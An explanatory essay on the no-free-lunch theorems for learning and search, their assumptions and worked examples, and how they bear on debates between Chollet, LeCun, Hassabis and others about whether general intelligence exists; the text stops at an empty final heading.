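# No-free-lunch theorems, the structure of real-world problems, and claims about general intelligence

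## What the no-free-lunch theorems say

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning and search. They show that every method does equally well on average over a suitably even spread of problems, so even the most careful learning algorithm scores no higher than random guessing. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the best-known ones in the 1990s, first for learning from examples and then, with William Macready, for search. The name comes from the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch, because a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

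The theorems come up in debates about artificial intelligence because they seem to rule out a system that is good at everything. Some people conclude that general intelligence is impossible, or an illusion. Others answer that the world is orderly, and that an average over every conceivable problem has little to do with the problems anyone meets. Both arguments depend on the theorems' assumptions, which are simple enough to check by hand.

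The underlying worry goes back to David Hume, who asked in 1739 what justifies inferring things we have not observed from things we have. Everyone expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. Logic alone does not support this expectation, since a last sunrise involves no contradiction. Experience supports it only if we assume that the future will resemble the past, and our only evidence for that assumption comes from the past, so the argument is circular. Hume concluded, as quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, that we have "no reason to draw any inference concerning any object beyond" those we have experienced. The site traces increasingly rigorous versions of this idea through Tom Mitchell in 1980 and Cullen Schaffer in 1994 to Wolpert in 1996. Some philosophers, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald report in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), read the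 theorems as "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Hume denied that we can justify expecting patterns to continue, and the theorems also seem to imply that expecting them to stop would work just as well.

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm (the learner) receives examples with their correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat", and returns a rule that labels any input, including inputs outside the examples. The true assignment of labels is the target. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners only on inputs missing from the training data, because a learner could look up the answers for inputs in that data.

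A very small case shows how the whole proof works. Suppose there are four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, each labeled yes or no. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible targets. The learner receives the labels of A, B and C, which are all yes. Only two targets agree with these labels, one in which D is yes and one in which D is no, so any prediction for D is right for one target and wrong for the other. This holds whether the learner continues the run of yeses, predicts that it will end, or ignores the data and always answers no. The same reasoning applies to each of the eight ways to label A, B and C, so every learner predicts D correctly for exactly eight of the sixteen targets.

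The same argument works with more inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible targets, or ways of labeling each kind tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, four targets remain. Any prediction about the last two kinds gets both right for one of those targets, one right for two, and neither right for one. All learners therefore have the same distribution of scores across the targets, as well as the same average. The general theorem is that for any finite set of inputs, and any training set that leaves some of them out, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs left out, if all targets are weighted equally. A version with noisy labels also holds. The result holds when all wrong labels count equally, but it can fail under other scoring rules.

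Weighting all targets equally is equivalent to choosing each label by flipping a fair coin. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, illustrates this with a function whose values were set in secret by rolling a die. Knowing the first two values doesn't help you predict the third. R. B. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995, soon after the first results appeared, that an equal weighting is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Described that way, the theorem is close to trivial, because it assumes there is nothing to learn.

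Wolpert draws a different lesson, using cross-validation as his example. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms, holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate that does worst. This is absurd, but it is still a fixed rule for getting from data to predictions, so it counts as a learner and the theorem covers it. In the 1996 paper, Wolpert showed that it beats cross-validation on "as many" targets as it loses on. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he grants that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation wins. He also insists that the theorems are not an argument for believing in the equal weighting. He uses the weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms, and the comparison shows that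 anyone who prefers cross-validation has assumed something about the world, even though nobody has managed to write the assumption down.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every such procedure contains an assumption. They reject the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent, because it depends on the equal weighting, which Wolpert has given no reason to accept. I think they are right about this, and Wolpert concedes most of the point in his later wording.

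### A failing task for every learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that for every learner there is a task on which it fails although another learner succeeds. This theorem needs no weighting of problems. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, writes the proof in a form that a computer can check, with exact numbers. If the labels are yes/no, the training set has m examples and there are more than 2m possible inputs, then for any learner there is a task on which some rule makes no mistakes, but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, outputs a rule whose error rate is above 1/8.

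The proof reuses the counting argument, applied to every way of labelling 2m inputs. A training set of m examples leaves out at least half of these inputs. For any missing input, the labellings fall into pairs that differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Its error on missing inputs therefore averages 1/2 across the labellings, and since these inputs make up at least half of the total, its overall error averages at least 1/4. At least one labelling must then give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and this is the bad task. On that task, the learner's error must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its expected error would be below 1/4.

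So the proof uses an even average over labellings, but the conclusion does not. This makes the result sturdier than Wolpert's theorem, since nobody can dismiss it by pointing out that real problems are not evenly spread. But it is also weaker, because it does not show that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on learners that predict the next item in an endless sequence. For every such learner, there is another that does well wherever the first does and in further cases, so there are always better learners but no best one.

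The theorem also does not establish whether the bad task ever arises in practice. The task depends on the learner, and the "other learner" that succeeds on it may ignore its data and always return the rule that happens to be correct. A learner could fail on such a task and still do well on every task people care about.

### The theorem for search

A search problem has a set of candidates, each with a value, and the aim is to find a good one with as few checks as possible. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design: the candidates are mixtures of chemicals, the value of a mixture is the chance of recovery, and each check is an expensive experiment. A search algorithm checks candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and uses the results so far to choose the next.

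Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that over all possible functions from candidates to values, any two such algorithms perform identically. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem like this, for any algorithms a and b, any number of checks m and any score k:

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

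Both sums run over all functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a has found on f after m checks, c is any rule that converts such a list into a score, and δ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. In words, algorithms a and b each score exactly k on the same number of functions.

Only eight functions assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of three points, few enough to list. Suppose the goal is to find a point with the value 1. Algorithm A checks points 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Algorithm B starts at point 2 and uses the value there to choose its next point. If the value is 0, it checks point 3 and then point 1. If the value is 1, it checks point 1 and then point 3.

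| Function (values at points 1, 2, 3) | A's values, in order | A's checks to reach a 1 | B's values, in order | B's checks to reach a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | never | 0 0 0 | never |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 3 | 0 1 0 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 |
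| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |

The algorithms differ on five of the eight functions, yet each needs one check on four functions, two checks on two, three checks on one, and fails on one. The counts match because both lists of values contain each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. This must be true for every algorithm. Someone who knows the algorithm and the sequence can reconstruct the function, because the first value belongs to the fixed starting point, that value determines the second point, and so on. Two functions therefore never produce the same sequence, so the eight functions must produce all eight sequences. The choice of algorithm changes only which function produces which sequence.

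It follows that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no faster than one that moves towards lower values. Wolpert and Macready extend the result to algorithms that make random choices. They also note that the theorem measures performance by the number of checks, ignoring running time, and that one algorithm can still beat another by a wide margin on a few functions while losing narrowly on many. A cautious user may therefore still have grounds to prefer one of them.

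### When the search theorem holds

Wolpert and Macready weighted all functions equally, but their conclusion also holds under a much weaker assumption. On the three functions in the table that have a single 1, algorithm A needs 3, 2 and 1 checks and B needs 2, 1 and 3, so both average 2. Removing 1 0 0 from this set breaks the tie, because A then averages 2.5 checks and B averages 1.5.

The two cases differ in whether shuffling a function's values among the points can produce a function outside the set. Shuffling any of the three single-1 functions always gives one of the three, but shuffling a function in the set of two can give one outside it. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that when all functions in a set are equally likely, every algorithm performs the same if and only if the set contains every shuffle of each of its members. Igel and Toussaint extended the result to arbitrary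 probabilities. They showed that no algorithm has an advantage if and only if every shuffle of a function is as likely as the function itself.

The "if" half follows from the argument about sequences, applied separately to each family of functions that are shuffles of one another. For the "only if" half, suppose that some function f is more probable than its shuffle g. One algorithm checks the points in their ordinary order, and another checks them in the correspondingly shuffled order. Each scores one point if it produces exactly the values of f in sequence, and zero otherwise. The first algorithm's expected score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so their expected scores differ.

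A distribution can meet this condition and still be far from uniform. In the three-point example, the three functions with a single 1 must have equal probabilities, as must the three functions with two 1s, but the condition doesn't restrict the probabilities of 0 0 0 and 1 1 1. The search theorem can therefore hold exactly even if the function is 0 0 0 nine times out of ten.

Symmetry under shuffling is enough for the search theorem but not for the learning theorem. If exactly one of 1,000 points has the value 1, the rest have the value 0, and every position is equally likely, no algorithm finds the 1 faster than any other, and each needs 500.5 checks on average. But an algorithm that predicts 0 for an unchecked point is nearly always right. Wolpert's theorem for learning needs a stronger symmetry, in which both values are equally likely for the next point given the labels already known.

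### Why realistic problems break the condition

One argument that real problems don't meet the shuffling condition is that hardly any set of functions does. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derived a formula for the number of sets that do. For three points and two values, it is 15 out of 255. For eight points and two values, it is 511 out of 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 4 in 10⁷⁵. But this argument depends on treating every set of functions as equally likely to be the one we face, which is the same kind of assumption that critics object to in the original theorems. Igel and Toussaint themselves ask whether the few sets that meet the condition might be the ones that matter in practice.

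Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that in most practical problems some candidates are close to one another, and close candidates have similar values. For example, the height of the ground, measured every ten metres along a walk, changes by a metre or two from one point to the next but may change by hundreds over the whole walk. If the heights were shuffled, the valley floor could end up next to the summit. The theorem applies only if shuffled landscapes are as probable as real ones, which is implausible. Igel and Toussaint prove more generally that if the jumps between neighbours in every function in a set are smaller than the largest difference between any two values of a single function in the set, some shuffles of those functions fall outside the set. The same is true if the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) is capped below the largest number that shuffling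 could produce.

The condition almost certainly fails for any realistic task distribution, meaning any realistic account of how probable each problem is. The theorems do not determine how much a good method gains from that failure. The condition fails in both of the following cases, which use the three single-1 functions from earlier. If 0 0 1 has a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, the best order of search, which begins at point 3, needs 1.99 checks on average, and the worst needs 2.01. If 0 0 1 has a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the best order needs 1.03 checks on average and the worst 2.97, a gap almost a hundred times larger. Igel and Toussaint claim only that a broken condition ensures "the possibility of a 'Free Appetizer'".

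The advantage may even be useless. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the condition fails, a difference is guaranteed under some measure of performance, but not necessarily one that anybody cares about. They also prove that the gain in search is limited under one distribution that strongly favours simple functions.

Knowing that the theorem's condition fails also doesn't tell you which method is better. Suppose you know that one of the three functions has probability 0.98 but have no idea which. Every order of search then takes 2 checks on average again. Wolpert and Macready make the general point. They agree that no class of problems in practice will have a flat distribution, but argue that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only if somebody knows the structure and builds it in. They support this with a theorem showing that algorithms also perform equally well when averaged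 over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, about the equivalent result for learning, that weighting all distributions equally is no better motivated than weighting all problems equally. I find that reply convincing against the claim that all algorithms are equal, but it doesn't help someone choose an algorithm when they know only that the world is somehow orderly.

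### Bias, entropy and complexity

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions to others that fit its data equally well. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have given the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The rule y = 2x fits these data and predicts 8 for the input 4. The rule y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits, but predicts 14. A learner that answers 8 therefore does so because of its bias. The term is not a criticism, since a learner without any bias would have no answer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this need for bias to be the valid lesson of the theorems. They add that the bias need not be built into the algorithm, because many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as input alongside the data, and the user supplies the bias by choosing that set.

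Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a source of outcomes is. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. The sixteen equally likely targets in the first example have an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen possibilities, and each new label adds a full bit regardless of how many labels came before. Wolpert described the setting as a "maximum-entropy universe" in a 1992 paper.

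The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. Unlike entropy, which is a property of a distribution, it is defined for a single object. A million characters that repeat "01" have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than storing the whole list. The first million binary digits of π pass many statistical tests for randomness, but their complexity is low because a short program computes them. An object is compressible if it has a description much shorter than itself.

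Changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No general procedure can compute an object's complexity. Compressing a file to a tenth of its size shows that its complexity is at most about that compressed size plus the length of the decompression program. A failed attempt to compress it doesn't show that its complexity is high, because a shorter program that produces the file may exist.

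A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, giving higher probabilities to those with shorter descriptions. Usually, a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. That ratio stays the same if both fit the data equally well. If the data are 1,024 times as likely under the longer hypothesis, the two become equally probable, and stronger evidence would favour the longer one. The best-known use of this idea is Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs with weights of this kind.

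A simplicity prior violates the shuffling condition. For example, a function that is 0 on the first five hundred of a thousand points and 1 on the rest has a very short description. Nearly all of its shuffles have long ones, so the prior makes the original far more probable than most of them. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, proved that the search theorem fails for functions weighted by description length, and also for sets of functions whose description lengths are sufficiently bounded.

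### Why most strings cannot be shortened

Few of all possible objects can be compressed by much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, and shortening one of them by at least k bits requires a program of at most n − k bits. There is one program of length 0, and there are at most two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs in total. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits or more.

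For k = 10 the bound is one string in 512, and for k = 20 it is about one in half a million. The bound does not depend on the string's length, the programming language or the programmer's skill, because there are too few short programs to produce more of the strings. A string can also represent the labels in a dataset of 1,000 yes/no examples. If all labellings are equally likely, the chance that one can be shortened by even a tenth, or 100 bits, is less than 1 in 2⁹⁹, roughly 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Wolpert's average over all targets is therefore almost entirely over targets without any pattern that a short program could express.

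Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) turn this count into a no-free-lunch theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, by storing the classifier and the corrections its predictions need. Random labels cannot be compressed much, so a classifier can save little more on them than its own length. For a million random yes/no labels, a classifier with a description of 10,000 bits can, with very high probability, save little more than 10,000 bits, or about one per cent. Its advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows. A larger classifier can do better on its training labels by storing them, but this gives it no basis for predicting the next one. A classifier much shorter than the data can do well only if the labels are compressible.

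## The view that no intelligence is general

Some researchers conclude from these theorems, and from the limits of human ability, that neither people nor machines can have general intelligence. In their view, every intelligent system is good at some range of problems and poor outside it, and people seem general only because they judge themselves on problems that suit them. These researchers object above all to the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The best-known proponents are François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. Both expect machines to become far more capable than they are now, but object to calling them general.

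### Chollet on the range of problems

In November 2017 Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The essay argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Its central claim is that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and Chollet offers the no-free-lunch theorem as proof. If intelligence is an algorithm for solving problems, he argues, it makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

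Chollet argues that an octopus has an intelligence specialised in being an octopus, and a human has one "specialized in the problem of being human". He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. The brain expects hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and it needs these expectations to gain control of a body. He adds that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence. On this view, an AI that improved only its own "brain" would be improving one part of a larger system.

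The octopus example shows that the human brain has an inductive bias, which the theorems require of any learner that beats chance, but it doesn't show how narrow that bias is. Yudkowsky replies that the problem of being human is broad enough to include going to the Moon.

Chollet (2019) made the argument more carefully in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He accepts that the theorems assume a uniform distribution of problems, and that the tasks people meet are not distributed that way. He still holds that human intellect is highly specialised compared with everything a mind could conceivably do. But he now treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to a stated scope, and distinguishes it from universality, which would cover every possible task.

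He defines the intelligence of a system as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of chess and reach the same skill, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent over that scope. Over another scope, such as learning languages, the order could reverse.

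The definition allows intelligence to be called general. Chollet built a benchmark on it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles require only knowledge close to what people are born with. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the benchmark, defines AGI as a system that matches "the learning efficiency of humans". He has thus moved from denying that general intelligence exists to insisting that anyone who uses the phrase state the range of tasks it covers.

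### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun has kept to the blunter position. In a talk in Paris while he was still at Meta, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He went further in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode released on 15 December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and humans are specialists. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because a good player must explore a huge tree of possible moves and human memory is too small for that.

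Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes LeCun's reason for using the word "illusion". LeCun said people are general over all the problems they can imagine, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". In his argument, people judge their own generality from a biased sample of problems. Similarly, a teacher who sits an exam he wrote himself will get a high mark, but the mark is little evidence of how he would do on questions that never occurred to him.

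This is a good reason not to infer universal ability from human success, but a weaker reason to call people narrow, since nobody may ever need to answer the missing questions. Chess does not illustrate the point, because people can imagine chess and can see that they lose to computers.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that the no-free-lunch theorem matters in practice, because any finite system must specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But he said that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable" given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's idealised computer, whose unlimited memory lets it run any program. He found it more remarkable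 that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

Hassabis's claim is compatible with the theorems. Extra time and memory do not help anyone predict labels set by fair coin flips. Extra data does, but for a finite list of inputs, "enough data" can mean every label, which leaves nothing to predict. But the Turing-machine standard is easy to meet. An old home computer with enough added memory could also run any learning program if its owner waited long enough, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. People differ from such a computer in how much they learn in a lifetime with the brains they have, and Hassabis's remarks about chess and hunter-gatherers are better evidence for that.

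Sullivan reports that others in AI and neuroscience raise an objection that doesn't rely on the theory of computation. They argue that someone who isn't the best at every task can still be a generalist, especially compared with a calculator.

### Goldfeder and colleagues on specialisation

In February 2026 LeCun returned to the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), written with three co-authors, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who had co-hosted the podcast. The paper distinguishes two reasons people give for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking, reasoning about space and understanding what they see. The other is that a human can specialise in any given task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper argues that both reasons are circular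 because they define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it.

In their account, evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world. This explains Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around, but soon master things people find hard, such as chess. Training does not remove people's limits. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, has adapted to chess as far as any human has, yet a program that easily beats him is not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do well and people do not.

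The chess example is weaker than it looks, because whether humans are bad at chess depends on whether they may use tools. Carlsen loses to chess programs when he plays without a computer, but people wrote those programs, and a few programmers with a computer and some months to prepare can beat any living player.

Goldfeder and colleagues also reply to Hassabis that they have not confused the two terms, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program given enough memory. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

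A device with 10¹⁵ bits of memory can represent only a tiny fraction of the rules that answer yes or no to every combination of 50 yes/no inputs. Each rule needs 2⁵⁰ answers, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, so there are 2 to the power of 1.13 × 10¹⁵ such rules. The device has at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it can represent fewer than one rule in 2 to the power of 10¹⁴. But every computer anyone will ever build has the same kind of limit, so the count doesn't single out human beings. It also gives every rule equal weight, and nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers. A device could miss almost all of these rules and still handle every rule that anyone has a use for.

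### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also frame the case for specialisation in terms of finite energy: a system that concentrates its energy on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's share for each task approaches zero.

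The argument from energy is separate from the search theorem. The theorem ignores running time, so it holds even for algorithms with unlimited energy. The argument from energy would apply even if every task were full of simple patterns, but it assumes that work on one task does little for the others. Suppose a student has 1,000 hours to divide equally among unrelated subjects. Ten subjects would get 100 hours each, and 1,000 subjects would get one hour each. If the student first spends 600 hours on reading and arithmetic, each of the 1,000 subjects gets only 24 more minutes, but the student starts each one with skills that took 600 hours to learn.

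Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure. But tasks can also compete for a network's capacity, they argue, so that training on one harms performance on another, which is called negative transfer. They compare this to biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them, and to markets, where competition removes firms that fall below the standard. They add that the general problem of planning a sequence of actions is intractable in the worst case, but that a system can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it handles. In their view, tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be given to different AI systems.

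All of this makes a tendency towards specialisation plausible. The size of the penalty for breadth depends on how much the tasks have in common, which has to be measured.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of the field. They require a definition of the goal to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they reject the usual candidates. They consider Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, unachievable. They find Chollet's definition inconsistent because he writes that human intelligence is "general" only "in a limited sense", which they call a contradiction in terms. This objection is too strict, because many ordinary words have limits built in. A general hospital, for example, does not have to treat every conceivable disease.

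They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, so it doesn't need to have every skill at the start. It doesn't have to be a single model, and they favour systems that combine specialised parts.

The proposal is unclear in two places. The abstract requires the system to surpass humans only at important tasks, while the definition in the main text covers every task humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't define "utility", which determines which tasks outside the human range count. They say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it does affect the measurement. If one system learns chemistry faster and another learns languages faster, their ranking depends on how much weight each subject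 gets.

### Majumdar on what "general" leaves out

Majumdar (2026) bases his argument in *The Relativity of AGI* on that dependence. He holds that the sentence "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a task distribution, a way of scoring performance, and a resource budget. The budget covers computation, memory, training examples, time and the use of outside tools.

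He then lists nine conditions that a general system must meet under those specifications, among them breadth, transfer from old tasks to new ones, and robustness. Breadth has this form:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn from the distribution, Π is the score of system A on that task within budget B, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Suppose δ is 10 per cent and an assistant passes every translation task but fails every chess task. The assistant meets the condition if 95 per cent of the tasks are translation, but the same assistant doesn't meet it if half of them are chess.

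Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy generality. His proof changes the distribution by adding a task that the system fails, and it works only if the added share is larger than δ. If the assistant starts with no failures and may fail 10 per cent of the time, a change of 1 per cent cannot push it past that limit. Arbitrarily small changes can do so only if the system is already at the limit. His theorem that no robustness guarantee holds under unrestricted disturbances has a similar gap, because its last step is valid only if the guarantee allows no failures.

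He also proves that a system's lowest average score, over all distributions on a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. He takes this to rule out any notion of AGI that is independent of the distribution. But the distribution affects a system's average only if its scores differ between tasks, and a system that scores at least 0.9 on every task averages at least 0.9 under every distribution. Also, if one system does at least as well as another on every task, no distribution can reverse their order.

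The more modest point still holds, and it explains much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. Hassabis asks what a brain could learn with enough time, memory and data, while Goldfeder and colleagues ask what it can do with the finite amounts it has. Both sides can be right, because they describe what a brain can do with different resources. Carlsen's defeats also depend on the resources allowed, because he plays without outside tools.

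### Three claims and what the theorems support

People in this debate conflate the claims that no system is best at everything, that no system is good at everything, and that no system can be good at everything that matters to people.

The theorems establish that no learner is best at everything, since Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved that every learner has a task on which another learner beats it. This conclusion is weak because it would still hold for a system that came a close second to the best specialist on every task, and most people would call such a system general.

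It also follows that no learner is good at everything, if "everything" includes every possible way of labelling the inputs. Suppose the labels are yes or no and the training data leave out 100 inputs. Every learner has the same distribution of scores across the possible labellings of those inputs, and gets at least 70 right on only about one labelling in 25,000. Majumdar adds a reason that doesn't depend on averages. A sufficiently broad family of tasks includes the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can do that correctly in every case. LeCun and his co-authors are therefore right that universal ability is impossible. Hassabis can agree, because he distinguishes general from universal intelligence.

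The theorems don't rule out a system that is good at everything that matters to people. In the example with four inputs, every learner predicted the last label correctly for exactly eight of the sixteen targets. Suppose people care about only two of the sixteen, the one where every label is yes and the one where every label is no. A learner that expects the run to continue is right on both. It still fails on eight of the others, as the theorem requires, but people don't care about those eight.

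Taken literally, this last claim is trivially true, because many people would like to know next week's lottery numbers and no system can predict a fair draw. The claim becomes interesting only if "good" means close to the best that anyone could do on that task. Whether it is true then depends on which tasks people care about, what patterns those tasks contain and what it takes to learn them all. A theorem that treats all problems alike contains no information about any of these.

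In a 2017 essay, Chollet concludes from a theorem about all possible problems that general intelligence does not exist, without asking which problems matter. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly state the theorem as the claim that no single method works best for every problem. But they could not consistently accept that no system can be good at everything that matters, because their Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would be good at all of it, given time to adapt.

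## The view that the real world is a special case

Others accept the theorems but deny that they matter in practice. They argue that the theorems average over every conceivable world, while an intelligent system has to work in only one. A well-known short statement of this view is *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. Steven Byrnes attributes the article to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, and Yudkowsky also used the argument in his 2017 reply to Chollet.

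### The argument from an ordered world

Proponents of this view accept the theorems. For every universe in which some action gains you $5, there is another in which the same action loses you $5, so no strategy makes money on average across all of them. This balance depends on counting disordered universes along with orderly ones. Ours is much more predictable than a universe in which "all the atoms have been placed at random". A strategy that suits our universe can therefore make money here, because the matching losses occur in universes where nobody lives. AISafety.info made the same argument about AGI in 2025.

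*Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the cancellation with sums. A program that can add gets the highest possible score on a test that awards a point for each correct answer, and the lowest on a test that deducts a point instead. Averaged over both tests, it does no better than a program that leaves every answer blank. But people constantly need correct sums and hardly ever need wrong ones, so the second test has almost no weight in practice.

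Byrnes concludes that the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI". It applies to guessing a randomly generated function, which he considers very different from making plans or inventing technology. He imagines one AI that does the work of the world's whole research system, producing original papers in every field every few minutes. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the world's researchers already do it collectively. Byrnes is right that it also wouldn't rule out a system whose researchers thought a thousand times faster or could copy themselves at will, because it doesn't limit their speed or number. But the theorem doesn't rule out perpetual-motion machines either, so its compatibility with such an AI is poor evidence that anyone can build one.

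### Limits that still apply

The Arbital article gives the impossibility of perpetual motion as an example of a limit that holds in our universe. It treats the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines, as another no-free-lunch theorem. The comparison is good because the law rests on a counting argument like the one for search. Just as two functions never produced the same sequence of values in that argument, two different exact states of an isolated system never develop into the same state. A machine that reliably turned any of a million states into one of a thousand cannot exist, because it would have to merge some of them.

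The second law of thermodynamics also depends on an even weighting. Physicists assume that all microscopic arrangements consistent with their measurements are equally probable, and for a gas at rest, experiments support this assumption. An even average is therefore sometimes appropriate, and whether it describes a given set of problems is a factual question.

The halting problem has no general solution, however orderly the universe is. But, as Arbital points out, programmers can choose programs that do stop, or ask only whether a program stops within the first quadrillion steps. Similarly, protein folding is too hard to solve efficiently in general, but living things use proteins that fold reliably.

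### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

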